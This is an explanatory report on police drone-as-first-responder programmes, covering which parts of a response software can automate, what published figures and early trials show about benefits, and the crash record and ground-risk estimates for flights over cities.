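# Automated police and surveillance drones: whether and when to give them operational roles

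## What do police drones do, and which parts are automated?

Police drones are small uncrewed aircraft that carry cameras and often a thermal sensor, a loudspeaker or a spotlight. Many forces fly them from patrol cars, to search a field for a missing person or to photograph a crash. Since 2018, drone as first responder (DFR) programmes have also spread. In these, a force keeps drones at fixed sites, usually on rooftops, and sends one to an emergency call, often ahead of any officer. *Drone as First Responder Programs* (King, Major and McCollum, 2023) traces the idea to Chula Vista, a Californian city of about 277,000 people, whose police started the first American programme in October 2018.

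A flight in those early programmes took several people. A teleoperator indoors steered the drone and its camera, a licensed pilot stood on a roof with a second controller in case a helicopter came near, and observers watched the sky. Software now does some of that work, and companies are selling software that would do more of it. Whether an automated drone should have an operational role (a task in live police work, with consequences for real people) depends a good deal on the task.

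### One call, five steps

*Drone as First Responder*, a January 2026 technology brief from the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center (CJTTEC), divides a typical response into five steps: triage, deploy, monitor and inform, return, and document. CJTTEC works on a grant from the US Department of Justice's research institute. Police1's *Inside Dallas PD’s Drone as First Responder program*, a trade-press article that relies on the sergeant in charge of the drones, describes a call that illustrates these steps. The caller says that an angry man is in the street, yelling and waving a gun.

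Triage is the choice of whether to send a drone at all. The Dallas pilots are police officers who watch incoming calls on the dispatch system. They send a drone to nearly every vehicle collision within range and rely on experience and intuition for other calls. According to CJTTEC, people in this job weigh the weather, the type of call, the distance, and whether another call needs the drone more. Software can help them by streaming live 911 audio, filtering out calls beyond a set boundary, and reading weather sensors on the drone's dock. Software can also make the decision for them. CJTTEC says that Aerodome, a product of the surveillance company Flock Safety, can determine whether a 911 call warrants a drone and then launch the nearest one. CJTTEC does not vouch for vendors' claims, and it gives no figure for how often Aerodome chooses wrongly.

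Deploying a drone means launching it and getting it to the scene. In Dallas, the pilot launched from a fire station less than a mile away, and the drone climbed to 400 feet and flew in a straight line. A pilot can steer the whole way, but with some products the pilot types an address or drops a pin on a map, and software flies the route.

Software transmitted the video to the Dallas pilot, who worked out what it showed and radioed the officers on the road. The pilot told them that the man had a cellphone in his right hand and nothing in his left, what he was wearing, and which way he was walking. The officers then switched off their lights and sirens.

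The return leg requires the least human involvement. A drone can fly back, land in its dock and recharge without anyone touching it, and staff might check it for damage only through the dock's cameras. Staff then enter the mission in the department's records, while software files the video and flight path and can post the flight on a public website.

### Who or what starts the flight

CJTTEC distinguishes three ways of launching drones from a fixed site. In Brookhaven, Georgia, pilots launch them manually on site. A communications operator listens to the live call and, if a drone would help, asks a pilot on one of two rooftops to send it up. In Dallas, pilots launch manually but remotely, from a real-time crime centre where staff watch cameras and other data feeds, and the drones leave from docks on fire stations. In an automatic launch, a signal from a sensor, typically a gunshot detector,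 or from other software starts the flight with little or no human input. CJTTEC calls dispatch with no human involvement the "next evolution" of these programmes, which implies that it was not yet ordinary practice in January 2026.

A drone launch can follow a sensor alert and still depend on a human pilot. Police in St. Louis intend to use drones to respond to alerts from ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system, but the department's own pilots operate the aircraft, according to Fernández in *Called 911?*. A gunshot alert can appear on a pilot's screen for the pilot to act on, or it can trigger the launch directly, and someone watching from the street could not tell which had happened.

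### How far the practice has spread

A pilot working indoors on the other side of town cannot see the drone. This is called flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), and a police force in the United States needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to do it, so waivers are a rough guide to interest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained the FAA's list of waivers through a freedom-of-information request, and *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026) presents the results.

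By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies, including fire departments, had received waivers under a faster process that the FAA introduced in April 2025. An FAA representative told EFF that the agency had granted 976 waivers in the roughly seven years before that. An exact growth rate can't be calculated from a count of agencies and a count of waivers, but EFF says the FAA issued more waivers in those ten months than in the previous seven years. A less reliable figure appears in a DRONERESPONDERS press release, *Drone as a First Responder Programs Rapidly Transform Law Enforcement Response Nationwide*, which puts the earlier total at 50 but notes that nobody had verified the statistic.

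EFF says some waiver holders have not yet launched a programme. Police in Chesterfield County, Virginia, opened theirs only in July 2026, though their FAA *Certificate of Waiver* has a 2024 number. The FAA issued that certificate under a different rule from the waivers EFF counted. Nobody seems to know how many programmes are flying. CJTTEC put the figure at "several dozen", but it took that from an EFF article of June 2024, before the rush.

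Britain has taken the same approach at fewer sites. London's Metropolitan Police began a trial in the borough of Islington in October 2025, in which trained operators launch the drone from the force's control room and fly it (Jacques, 2025, *MPS to pilot ‘drones as first responder’*). Eight months later the force had nine drones at three sites going to about 200 incidents a week, and it wanted to cover every London borough within a year, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met to announce ambitious plans to scale drones, LFR and AI*. The British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, keep drones in seven docking boxes, and human pilots fly them all from one centre at London Bridge, Professional Security reported in September 2026.

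### Seven tasks that software could take

"Automated" is too imprecise a word for police drone work, which involves at least seven tasks, because a force can automate one and have people do the rest.

Vendors most often advertise the automation of two tasks, deciding to launch and flying to the scene. Either can be automated without the other: software can fly a route that a person chose, and a person can hand-fly a drone that a sensor launched. Automated flying also changes how many people a programme needs. In September 2025 the FAA allowed a single pilot at the Las Vegas police to oversee up to four drones at once, and a dozen more agencies have since received similar approval, including the New York and San Francisco police. These details come from *The BVLOS revolution continues*, an advertisement by Skydio, which makes the drones. Skydio's selling point is that a pilot can send a second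 drone to a new call while software flies the first one home.

Avoiding a fixed obstacle such as a wall is a different problem from avoiding a moving aircraft such as a helicopter. The police chief of Redmond, Washington, told CJTTEC that his department valued the collision avoidance on its drones. He also plans to add ground radar because local companies want to fly delivery drones in the same airspace. He apparently does not expect the drones to avoid all other air traffic on their own.

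Following a target means keeping a moving person or car in the picture. A pilot can do this with a joystick, or software can do it by locking on to the image. Published accounts often leave out which method was used. Fox 5 DC's *Fairfax County Police launch 'Drone as First Responder' program*, a story written from a police press release, describes a man in Fairfax County, Virginia, who ran from officers through yards and over fences while a drone "maintained visual contact" and guided units to him. Trained staff operate Fairfax's drones, but it is unclear from the story whether one of them or a program kept the camera on the man.

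Most of the dispute will be over automated recognition of people or objects. Drones can already read number plates. EFF reports that Flock Safety added plate reading to its drones in 2025 with very little extra software. Face recognition may follow. Sampson, a former UK surveillance camera commissioner, writes in *Within line of sight* that small civilian drones are being fitted with face recognition and with software that identifies people by their walk. Recognition can also happen after the flight, because police can store drone footage and analyse it like any other video.

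The best-known successes of these programmes, such as the Dallas cellphone case, also involved recognising objects, but people did the recognising. In Fairfax, a man reported for aiming a bow and arrow at cars turned out to have a stick. King and colleagues report that a teleoperator in Chula Vista in 2019 watched a man light a cigarette with his supposed handgun. These cases are decent evidence that a person with a good aerial camera can correct a mistaken caller, but they don't show how well software labels objects.

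The next task is recommending a response, such as how many officers to send, whether to send an ambulance, or whether to close a lane. Dallas pilots make these recommendations by radio. A program that described the scene in words and proposed what to send would do the same job, but people would have less chance to ask what the drone's camera had shown.

The last task is acting on a person. A drone with a loudspeaker can give orders, and some models can drop a defibrillator or Narcan, a nasal spray that reverses opioid overdoses. Using a weapon would also fall under this task, but many departments forbid arming drones in their published policies, including those of Chula Vista, Brookhaven and Montgomery County, Maryland. Police in Warren, Michigan, also rule out weapons, along with face recognition and random surveillance flights, according to WVPE's *Warren’s police and fire departments launch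 drone first-responder program* (2026).

Mistakes in some of these tasks are more serious than in others. A needless launch drains a battery and films people without cause, while mislabeling an object in someone's hand may lead officers to approach that person with guns drawn.

### What "autonomous" usually means

In press and sales material, "autonomous" tends to refer to one or two of the seven tasks, most often the flying. Fernández writes that New York's police drones "fly autonomously" to priority calls, and in the same sentence that they are deployed remotely from station houses. This describes the flight but not who picks the call or interprets the video. BRINC, a drone maker, offers what CJTTEC calls autonomous deployment, but a staff member enters the address. Aerodome's version also automates the decision to send the drone. Two products sold to a city council as "autonomous" may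 therefore have quite different powers, and the council would do better to ask about each task.

Miami Beach and Chesterfield County show how much practice varies, even with the same supplier. Both buy from Skydio.

The Miami Beach police fly most missions by hand, because the city is dense and the pilots work closely with officers on the ground. In January 2026 CJTTEC reported that they were also trying out an automatic launch. When an officer at a traffic stop asks for backup, Skydio's software picks up the position broadcast by the officer's body camera, and a drone takes off, flies to the officer and starts filming, all without manual flight input. Of the seven tasks, software handles the launch and the flying, while the officer still judges that something is wrong and asks for help. CJTTEC does not mention software that interprets the scene on arrival. The department normally uses at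 least two people, one to fly and study the picture and one to handle the radio.

Chesterfield County keeps its three drones on the roofs of three schools, in areas with many calls for service, according to WTVR's *Chesterfield County launches drone-as-a-first-responder program, first of its kind in Central Virginia*. The county's policy requires a human pilot on every flight and forbids firearms on the drones. "AI is still a thing in question right now," the police chief said in WVTF's *Chesterfield County Police say new Drone First Responders won't be armed*. "We rely on our people." The department has also said the drones will not conduct random patrols, according to The Richmonder's *Chesterfield now using drones to assist emergency response*.

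As reported, Chesterfield's rule against AI "on the flight sticks" requires a human pilot, which limits automation in only one of the seven tasks. It is less clear whether software may still steer the drone around a chimney or land it on its dock. The rule does not by itself prevent anyone from running recognition software on the video later, though the county says nobody will use the footage to train AI.

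### False alerts, misses and base rates

Software that detects things such as gunshots, weapons or wanted cars can make two kinds of error. A false alert, or false positive, is a signal that something is present when it is not, as when the software mistakes a firework for a gunshot and a drone launches. A miss, or false negative, is a failure to signal something that is present, such as a knife. Setting the software to signal on weaker evidence reduces misses but increases false alerts.

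False alerts cause more trouble when the base rate is low, meaning that the thing sought is rare among everything the system examines. Very few of the number plates a drone films in an afternoon will belong to wanted cars, and each of the others could raise a false alert. Software that seldom misreads a plate can therefore still produce a list of hits that is mostly wrong. The Miami Beach launch largely avoids this problem because an officer who asks for backup nearly always wants it, but the problem does affect a lamp-post microphone that has to tell gunfire from every other bang in the city.

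## What is gained by sending a drone first?

The argument for deploying drones now is that they could save lives. In 2022, 1,201 people, including officers, died in gun-related incidents between police and the public. In *A letter to the American public*, Charlton, a senior marketing manager at Skydio who used to investigate crime scenes for the Las Vegas police, writes that many of them could have lived if the officers had known more before they arrived. She wants drones "deployed at scale now". She points out that a body camera mostly records what the officer can already see, whereas a drone can show the scene while the officer is still driving. She doesn't estimate how many deaths drones would prevent. But if they prevented one in a hundred, a year's delay across the country would mean about a dozen more deaths, which is a serious reason not to wait for perfect evidence.

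Police chiefs cite particular calls as evidence, such as the one in Dallas where a pilot saw that a reported gun was a phone. In Fairfax County, the drone took 57 seconds to reach a man whose supposed bow and arrow was a stick, and officers then downgraded their response, according to WTOP's *‘2026 difference maker’* (2026). The National League of Cities' *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026), which the drone maker BRINC wrote, describes a more dangerous case. A military veteran in Queen Creek, Arizona, who had talked about wanting to die, was taunting officers on a busy street and repeatedly reaching behind his back. Drone video from several angles showed that his hands were empty, so the officers planned a less-lethal response and took him into custody.

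Police chiefs also argue that drones help with staff shortages. Cincinnati's police were about 140 officers short when they began looking at drones. Their chief of staff now says that 21% of the time they can call off an officer who would otherwise have gone, which she calls "the biggest return". She is quoted in Police1's *The hidden return on DFR*, which covers a session that Skydio sponsored at a 2026 police conference. Fenley reports in *Calif. PD unveils new DFR unit* that three drones in Fresno, California, helped on 275 calls after a launch in March. On 148 of those calls, the pilots identified a person or vehicle of interest before officers arrived. In Police1's *Why cities must adopt drone as first responder (DFR) programs*, a police veteran urges city leaders to act now, partly to secure grants.

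Departments tend to publish the drone's results as percentages, showing how often it arrived first and how often no officer had to go. Every figure in the table comes from a police force, a city or a company that sells the drones. The lowest rate of first arrivals is from a two-week pilot that the City of Bloomington, Minnesota, ran in late May. The highest share of calls closed without an officer is from a Skydio marketing guide.

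| Department | Drone arrived first | No officer needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, Georgia | 72% | — | CJTTEC |
| Schenectady, New York | 57% | 33% | National League of Cities |
| Fresno, California | — | about 20% | Fenley |
| Cincinnati, Ohio | — | 21% | Police1 |
| Orlando, Florida | 77% | — | Police1 |
| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | 83% | — | Police1 |
| Lakewood, Colorado | 80% | 41% | Skydio |
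| Bloomington, Minnesota | 47% | — | City of Bloomington |

### What the percentages leave out

Brookhaven's 72% covers only the calls to which staff chose to send a drone. The city's two launch sites reach about half of its area, and before requesting a drone the operator considers, among other things, whether it would have a clear view. Montgomery County, Maryland, puts its drones where calls are most frequent and doesn't fly to crimes that are already over, according to its police department's *Drone as First Responder (DFR) Program*. These practices are sensible, but they mean that the percentages describe favourable calls. The percentages also have no comparison group, so they don't show whether the same calls would have ended the same way if an officer had arrived two minutes later with no drone overhead.

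Arrival times are also hard to compare because departments start the clock at different moments and average over different calls. Chula Vista's police report that their drones arrive in about 97 seconds. According to Coptrz, a drone seller, that average covers only the missions on which the drone arrived before the patrol car. Government Technology's *Drone Cops*, an analysis of the department's public data, gives about 3.5 minutes for urgent calls in 2024, against nearly eight for patrol. Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025) reports four to five minutes for 911 calls, against six to nine for officers. All of these figures may be accurate, and the drone is faster in each case. But a council that compared the 97 seconds with the patrol average of nearly eight minutes would overstate the gain.

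A call that ends without an officer is harder to interpret. Cincinnati's examples include a collision where the cars have already left and an obstruction that somebody has already moved. San Francisco's police gave Mission Local (2026) the example of an illegally parked car that has gone by the time the drone arrives. On some of these calls the drone saves an officer a wasted trip, but others would have sat in a queue until the caller rang back to cancel, with no officer sent. Pilots will also sometimes close a call that needed an officer. A drone overhead can't show why somebody inside a building dialled 911 and said nothing, and none of the percentages comes with a count of calls pilots closed that later turned out to need an officer. Orlando's police seem alert to this risk. When one caller reports gunfire and the drone shows nothing, they still send officers, but fewer and less urgently.

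Schenectady's count of avoided dispatches depends heavily on how flights are recorded. According to BRINC, the department's dashboard listed 1,437 flights and 413 avoided dispatches on 27 May 2026. By 9 June it listed 1,529 flights and 497 avoided dispatches. That is 84 more avoided dispatches from 92 more flights, a rate of 91%, compared with 29% up to 27 May. Arrests rose by 22 over the same two weeks, and police don't usually arrest anyone on a call that no officer attends. Staff almost certainly relabelled some older flights or entered them late. This isn't necessarily improper, but it makes the 33% in the table a weak basis for a budget.

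Any count of the hours saved should also subtract the hours spent running the drones. Cincinnati took officers off patrol to fly its drones and later doubled the size of the unit. Chula Vista first tried to cover the program's salaries from its existing budget, but that failed and the city council approved $1.5 million a year, according to *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (Maftah, 2026), a review for a police oversight board in Berkeley, California. Brookhaven estimates that sending a drone costs about a tenth as much as sending an officer in a car, but on most calls the city sends both and so does not save the cost of the officer.

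### The calls that drones attend

Chula Vista has the longest record, and Government Technology's analysis gives a fair idea of the daily work. In 2023 the drones went to about 4,600 calls, or 5% of everything the department handled. Over the life of the programme, nearly 12% of drone dispatches were for a disturbance involving a person, 6% for mental health evaluations, 5% for domestic violence, and 3% each for welfare checks and reports of a person down. The remaining flights, more than two-thirds of the total, were spread over many smaller categories. Some of the labels are vague. "Unknown problem", which the department has begun to replace, could mean a caller who screamed and said nothing else.

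Gun calls are not among the five most common types of call. The argument that drones prevent deaths therefore rests on a small part of what they do, and a department could report fast arrivals and many avoided trips without having prevented a shooting. Charlton may still be right, since rare calls can matter most, but the published averages can't support her claim.

The benefit also differs by type of call. Government Technology found that pilots were most likely to close a call without an officer when it concerned a disturbance, a suspicious person or a welfare check. For domestic violence and assaults, the drone often helped most by recording evidence of what happened before officers arrived. The department counts 3,038 arrests in which drones "assisted", from more than 20,000 calls, but that total does not show how many of those people would have got away without a drone.

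### Controlled studies

Matt Dorsey, a San Francisco supervisor who supports the drones, told Mission Local that research backs these programmes. He pointed to a blog post on the International Association of Chiefs of Police website. The post was labelled "sponsored content" and linked prominently to Skydio's marketing. There is very little independent research on these programmes.

The main study is by Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist who spent 20 years as a police officer in Salt Lake City. From December 2025 to April 2026 he worked with the Montgomery County police on what his employer calls the world's first randomised trial of drones as first responders. In a randomised trial, chance decides which cases get the treatment, so the treated and untreated groups should otherwise be alike. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential*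 reports the results.

Across 652 deployments, drones arrived a median of 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrol units. When both went, the drone arrived first nearly 74% of the time. In almost half of the deployments, the drone arrived before anyone had dispatched an officer. Drone pilots judged that 19.5% of deployments, or about 127, needed no officer in person.

These figures are better than any in the table because an outside researcher produced them and measured from the time of the call. WTOP's *Drones by the numbers* (2024) gives an average of just over one minute from the same county's dashboard, which presumably started timing much later. Still, all of the trial's published numbers either compare a drone with a patrol car or count the pilots' own judgments, and showing that a drone can outrun a car in traffic doesn't require a randomised trial. Randomisation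 is useful for comparing similar calls with and without a drone. For that comparison, the University of South Carolina reports only that response times improved overall, even for calls where no drone flew, apparently because patrol officers had less to do. Its article doesn't give the size of that improvement or say whether the trial randomised calls, shifts or days, and no full paper seems to be public yet.

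Some of the drone's head start also comes from its operators learning of the call sooner. Montgomery County's drone staff listen to 911 calls live and can launch before a dispatcher has processed the call, while patrol officers wait to be told. The listening software can also stream calls to officers, according to CJTTEC, so a city could get part of the head start without buying a drone.

We do not yet know whether earlier information makes anyone safer. Brandon Henderson, a defence lawyer in Cleveland, told Fernández that a drone "cannot make an arrest, secure a scene, or put hands on a patient." Mourtgos and his colleagues have finished a second study, with a large urban police department that the university does not name. It measures time to clearance, or how long an incident takes to resolve once officers respond, and should also cover officers' workload, use of force and costs. They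 expected to publish in the summer of 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early October. If the results show less use of force where drones fly, they will be the first good evidence for the argument from deaths.

If Mourtgos's finding about calls without drones holds up, officers reach other calls sooner when a drone takes work off them. The next trial would then underestimate the drone's benefit if it compared drone calls with other calls in the same district, because both groups would have benefited.

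A planned San Francisco trial could detect this. Coles (2026) registered the plan, *Trial Phoenix*, on behalf of the city's police department. For each eligible lower-priority call, the pilot flips a coin to decide whether to send a drone. Coles would compare calls that got a drone with those in the same district that did not, and with similar calls in a control district. The outcomes are how long a call waits, how long it takes to clear and how it ends. Coles expects about 2,500 calls a month in the drone district and 2,200 in the control district, for three months.

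No results are out, and the trial may not have begun. When Coles last updated the registration, on 1 April, the trial was still "in development", with drones due to fly from 18 May to 31 August. In June, Mission Local reported that the police planned a drone pilot for the autumn in SoMa, a central neighbourhood. This may be the same project running late. If so, it would overlap with new district boundaries, which were due to take effect on 1 October and to bring the local station an estimated 23% more calls. The station had also gone from 91 patrol officers to 111 since December. The coin flips would still give a fair comparison within the district, provided that pilots always follow the first flip. But the comparison with the control district would mix the effect of drones with the effects of new boundaries and extra officers.

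As of June, the department had also not decided whether to count a drone's arrival in its public response times. If it does, the official figures will improve even where officers arrive no sooner, as the president of a local residents' association told Mission Local he feared. Trial Phoenix covers only lower-priority calls, so a good result would justify sending drones to calls about parked cars but would not settle whether to send them to calls about armed suspects.

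Maftah used a different measure, the clearance rate, which is roughly the share of reported crimes that police solve. In San Francisco, the average rate for robbery, assault and burglary, which drones often attended, rose by 3.3 percentage points in the year before the drones and 3.9 in the year after. For a comparison group of rape, arson and larceny, with little or no drone use, the rise was 1.2 points in the first year and 7.1 in the second. Maftah concludes that the crimes with drones underperformed, but warns that the comparison is descriptive, not causal. The result also depends on arson, whose clearance rate jumped from 9.2% to 27.1%. Without arson, the comparison group's yearly rise shrank by about 0.9 points between the two years, which puts the drone crimes slightly ahead, so the comparison is not useful evidence for either side. Maftah makes a stronger point that no peer-reviewed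 work supports the claims about safety and de-escalation.

### What automation would add

Almost none of this evidence separates the benefits of automating a drone from those of simply having one. In the Montgomery County trial, people listened to the calls, trained pilots flew the drones, and contractors stood on the rooftops. San Francisco's police say sworn officers will fly their drones. The Calgary Police Service (2026) began a 90-day trial on 10 September that also uses remotely piloted drones. Charlton's letter is about "autonomous" drones, but most of the benefits she lists come from a camera arriving early, whether or not a person flies it.

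Automation could make that camera arrive earlier, though perhaps not by much. Montgomery County's drones fly at up to about 35 miles an hour, so a mile takes a little under two minutes however they are launched. If the one-minute average on the county's dashboard measured only the flight, then roughly three and a half of the 4.6 minutes in Mourtgos's trial passed before take-off. The two figures come from different years, so this is a rough guess. An automatic launch would save less than that, because the caller would still have to explain what is wrong first.

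Launching a drone automatically when a gunshot sensor goes off might save minutes, because nobody has to call first, but these sensors are prone to false alerts. In Orlando's partly automated system, software picks out keywords such as "gunfire" from emergency calls and alerts staff, who decide whether to launch. We can't tell from the city's 77% figure how much of the drones' lead is due to the alerts.

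The larger gain may be in staffing. If drones flew from docks and one pilot oversaw several, a force that had to take officers off patrol to fly them would return some to patrol. A trial could measure whether this would save more than the docks and software cost, and whether a pilot watching several drones closes calls as accurately as a pilot watching one.

No study seems to have measured what is gained by sending an automated drone first. The nearest thing is a federal research grant application, which Mourtgos has joined, to study drones that launch from autonomous pods with no operator on the roof.

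## How safe is automated flight over a city?

A falling drone can kill a passer-by, and a drone in the wrong place can hit an aircraft. Both kinds of accident seem to be rare, but it is hard to say how rare. In most of the police drone crashes that investigators have written up, an officer was flying the drone by hand from nearby. Risk models usually assume a failure rate because good measurements are scarce.

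Software that flies a drone needs a fallback for each thing that can go wrong. The common ones are to return to the launch point, land on the spot, hover, or open a parachute, but a fallback that suits one failure can be dangerous in another.

### Lost link and lost position

A pilot in a control room steers the drone over a radio or mobile-phone link. If the link drops, the drone typically hovers briefly in case the signal comes back, then flies home, or lands where it is if the battery is too low. Nobody can steer it on the way home, so avoiding an obstacle such as a crane depends on the return height that staff set beforehand and on the drone's own sensors. Landing on the spot is riskier still over a city, because the drone may come down on a road.

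Dorset Police lost a drone over Poole in November 2020. The wind at 400 feet was stronger than forecast and above the manufacturer's limit, and the drone drifted out of the pilot's sight and stopped communicating. It then landed automatically, hitting an empty first-floor balcony on a house. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that a battery had disconnected and cut part of the power, according to a summary of its *Final Report UAV DJ Matrice M210, manoeuvring, Poole Dorset UK* (2022). The AAIB also criticised the user manual and the lack of status information for the pilot. DroneDJ's *Did this police drone crash help DJI improve the M300?* (2022) reports the investigators' warning that the propellers could have seriously injured anyone standing on the balcony.

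A similar fault probably brought down a police drone in Taylor, Michigan, in July 2025. The drone was responding to a parental kidnapping when it lost contact with its pilot, failed to reconnect within 120 seconds and crashed. Its maker, BRINC, blamed a rare communication failure between the battery and the aircraft, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Taylor police drone crashes, department says online video is fake*. In both cases, the pilot saw a lost link that was partly a power problem. If software treats every lost link as a radio problem, it may send a failing drone home over more rooftops when the drone should come down immediately.

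Flying home also requires a reliable position, which usually comes from GPS. Tall buildings can block or reflect the satellite signals. Many drones can use their cameras to hold still for a while, but this can fail in mist or darkness, and the drone then drifts with the wind. DroneDJ describes a police pilot who pressed the return-to-home button on a drone that had no GPS, so the function didn't work. The drone would still have responded to the control sticks, but the pilot never used them again, and it drifted away.

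One of the AAIB's recommendations after Poole, which Drone News Africa quotes in part, was about landing a drone safely "without reference to video or telemetry" when it can no longer hold its position. A pilot outdoors can try this by watching the aircraft, but a remote pilot indoors across town has only the video and telemetry, so the software has to manage the landing alone.

### Battery and motor failure

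A drone with four rotors usually can't stay level on three, so if one motor stops, it can't hover, return or make a controlled landing. The AAIB (2019) reported that a police drone flying back from a search in Manchester in January 2019 spiralled into a stream "without warning" after one of its four motors failed. A Norfolk police pilot whose drone failed that June had one second's warning. He thought the authorities should bring back restrictions on flying in congested areas, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Incident DJI Matrice 210 Unregistered, Tuesday 11 June 2019*.

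Thompson (2020), in *Crash warning issued over police drones*, reported that the AAIB had listed 16 crashes of the same series of drones within 18 months, seven of them flown by police or emergency services. The AAIB also found that moisture inside the aircraft could make it malfunction without warning. One of the seven probably came down in Leicester, where a police pilot had judged the drone's official weather rating good enough for a training flight in the rain.

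A police drone crashed in West Bridgford, a suburb of Nottingham, on 1 June 2026. Officers were using it to search for suspects at about 4.23 am when one of its folding arms gave way, and the 7.2-kilogram aircraft fell from about 380 feet onto a residential street. It hit nobody, but the Air Accidents Investigation Branch concluded that it would probably have killed anyone it struck, according to UKNIP's *Police Drone Crash in West Bridgford Could Have Killed*.

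Flight data showed the drone falling at 3,740 feet per minute, or about 19 metres per second, while it was still 250 feet up. At that speed it had about 1,300 joules of kinetic energy. For comparison, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses 290 joules as a non-lethal limit when it models a drone sliding along the ground (*Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft*, 2024).

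The controller warned the pilot to land and check the drone's arms. Nine seconds later it displayed a propulsion error, and the pilot looked up to see the drone falling. Automating the response to the first warning wouldn't have helped much, because no ordinary drone can make a controlled landing from 380 feet in nine seconds.

The cause was an unsecured locking collar. The pilot had put the arms in position at the start of the shift, and the force's checklist didn't require another check before each flight. The AAIB had suspected an unlocked arm in a 2021 crash of the same model in Gloucestershire. A drone that stays in a dock may avoid this mistake because no officer has to unfold it, but no officer handles it between flights either. In another police crash, the AAIB thought a battery had probably disconnected because it wasn't fully latched or because repeated use had worn the latch, according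 to DroneXL (2023), a trade site. A busy dock would wear out such parts faster, and a camera pointed at the drone might not show the wear.

A parachute is the only one of the four fallbacks that helps once the motors have failed. It needs enough height to open and a trigger that still works after the failure, and the wind can carry the drone sideways, perhaps into traffic. The Taylor police drone that crashed had no parachute, and the department has since fitted them to its other drones. The lithium battery can still catch fire after a slow descent. On 30 June 2026 a New York police drone malfunctioned and fell near a World Cup fan zone in Brooklyn, and its battery caught fire on the pavement, according to sUAS News's *Drone as first responder?* (2026). The drone was made by Skydio, which had advertised "zero-failure security" for the tournament.

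### Obstacles

Drones with obstacle avoidance use cameras or other sensors to detect what is ahead, then stop or steer around it. Thin wires are particularly hard to detect because they take up little of the picture.

In the case with the worst injury, Kent Police launched a drone of about four kilograms in Sheerness on 2 August 2025 to look for an assault suspect. It struck an overhead cable, fell and seriously injured a child. The AAIB said that the pilot hadn't spotted the cable and that nobody had identified the hazard during the rapid deployment, according to Newsbeast's *Αστυνομικό drone έπεσε πάνω σε παιδί τραυματίζοντας το σοβαρά στο χέρι*, a Greek news report. This was the police watchdog's first investigation into a police drone injuring a member of the public in the UK.

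Fixed launch sites should reduce this risk. Staff can map the wires around a rooftop once, and the drone can then cross the city well above most other wires. The risk returns whenever a fallback procedure brings the drone down somewhere nobody has surveyed.

Avoidance software is hard to test. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) explains that a drone can pass a simulated obstacle test in one run and fail the same test in another, sometimes because it takes a different path. This happens mostly in difficult cases, which are the ones a city should care about. A single demonstration of a drone avoiding a wall is therefore weak evidence that its avoidance software is safe.

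### Crewed aircraft

On 10 August 2021 a York Regional Police drone was hovering at 400 feet near Buttonville airport, outside Toronto, when a Cessna on final approach flew into it. The student and instructor thought they had hit a bird and landed safely with a damaged engine cowling. The collision destroyed the drone.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A21O0069* describes several safeguards that failed. The police pilot knew that he needed authorisation to fly there but didn't request it, because the operation involved a potentially armed person and his colleagues were waiting for pictures. The authorisation system could not prioritise police requests, and in 2022 the average response time was nine hours. When investigators later requested authorisation for the same location and height, air traffic control refused and told them to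 request 100 feet instead. The drone's software normally requires pilots to confirm that they have authorisation, but the manufacturer had removed that prompt at the police force's request.

An officer had agreed to watch the drone, but nobody had trained or briefed him, and he was looking at the video on a television. The pilot was handling the drone, its camera, a police radio, an aviation radio and questions from colleagues. The investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy to notice the Cessna's radio calls or its engine.

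The drone also had a receiver for ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions. The Cessna had no ADS-B transmitter, so the receiver gave no warning. The Cessna's pilots were looking out for traffic, but a small black drone straight ahead would have appeared almost motionless against the buildings behind it.

Software could have prevented part of this by refusing to take off without a clearance, but it would not have detected the Cessna with that receiver. Hovering put the drone in danger by keeping it in one place on the approach path for more than two minutes, even though it seems the most cautious of the fallbacks.

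The outcome could have been worse. Canadian researchers fired a 2.6-pound drone at airliner-type windshields and wing edges, and it did substantially more damage than the four-pound birds in earlier tests. But they tested at 140 and 250 knots, and the Cessna was flying at about 65. In July 2026 a drone also hit a Los Angeles police helicopter during a brush fire and forced it to land with minor damage, according to Police1's *Drone crashes into LAPD helicopter as first responders fight brush fire* (2026). The article doesn't say who was flying the drone.

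### Estimating deaths on the ground

Aviation engineers estimate the risk to people below by multiplying four numbers:

**expected deaths per flight hour = failures per hour × people per square metre × area struck × chance that a strike kills**

*Third Party Risk Modelling and Assessment for Safe UAV Path Planning* (2021) uses essentially this formula. It multiplies the probability of a crash by the number of people hit and the fatality rate, and calculates the number of people hit from the impact area and the population density. Some models also include the probability of hitting a particular place, as *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022) explains.

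Here is an example for a drone less than a metre across flying over a fairly dense suburb. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any particular police drone.

| Quantity | Illustrative value | Reason for the value |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per flight hour | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | A common assumption for urban flights |
| People per square metre | 0.005 | 5,000 people per square kilometre |
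| Area struck | 6.5 square metres | EASA's value for drones up to 1 metre across |
| Chance that a strike kills | 1 | A cautious assumption |

The product is 0.00000325, or about 3.3 deaths per million flight hours.

Europe's standard method for assessing riskier drone flights, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The September 2025 edition, in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), keeps that target. EASA chose it so that drones would pose no more risk to uninvolved people than crewed aviation does. The death rate in the example is about three times the target.

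Changing the assumptions can reverse the result. If nine in ten people are under roofs that the drone can't break through, the estimate falls to about 0.3 deaths per million hours, well within the target. Over a district with 50,000 people per square kilometre, it rises tenfold.

The area struck matters as much. EASA's value for this area rises from 6.5 to 65 square metres once a drone is more than a metre across. The agency accepts that these values may be too conservative and lets operators calculate their own. EASA's formula gives about four square metres for a 90-centimetre multirotor drone that falls steeply.

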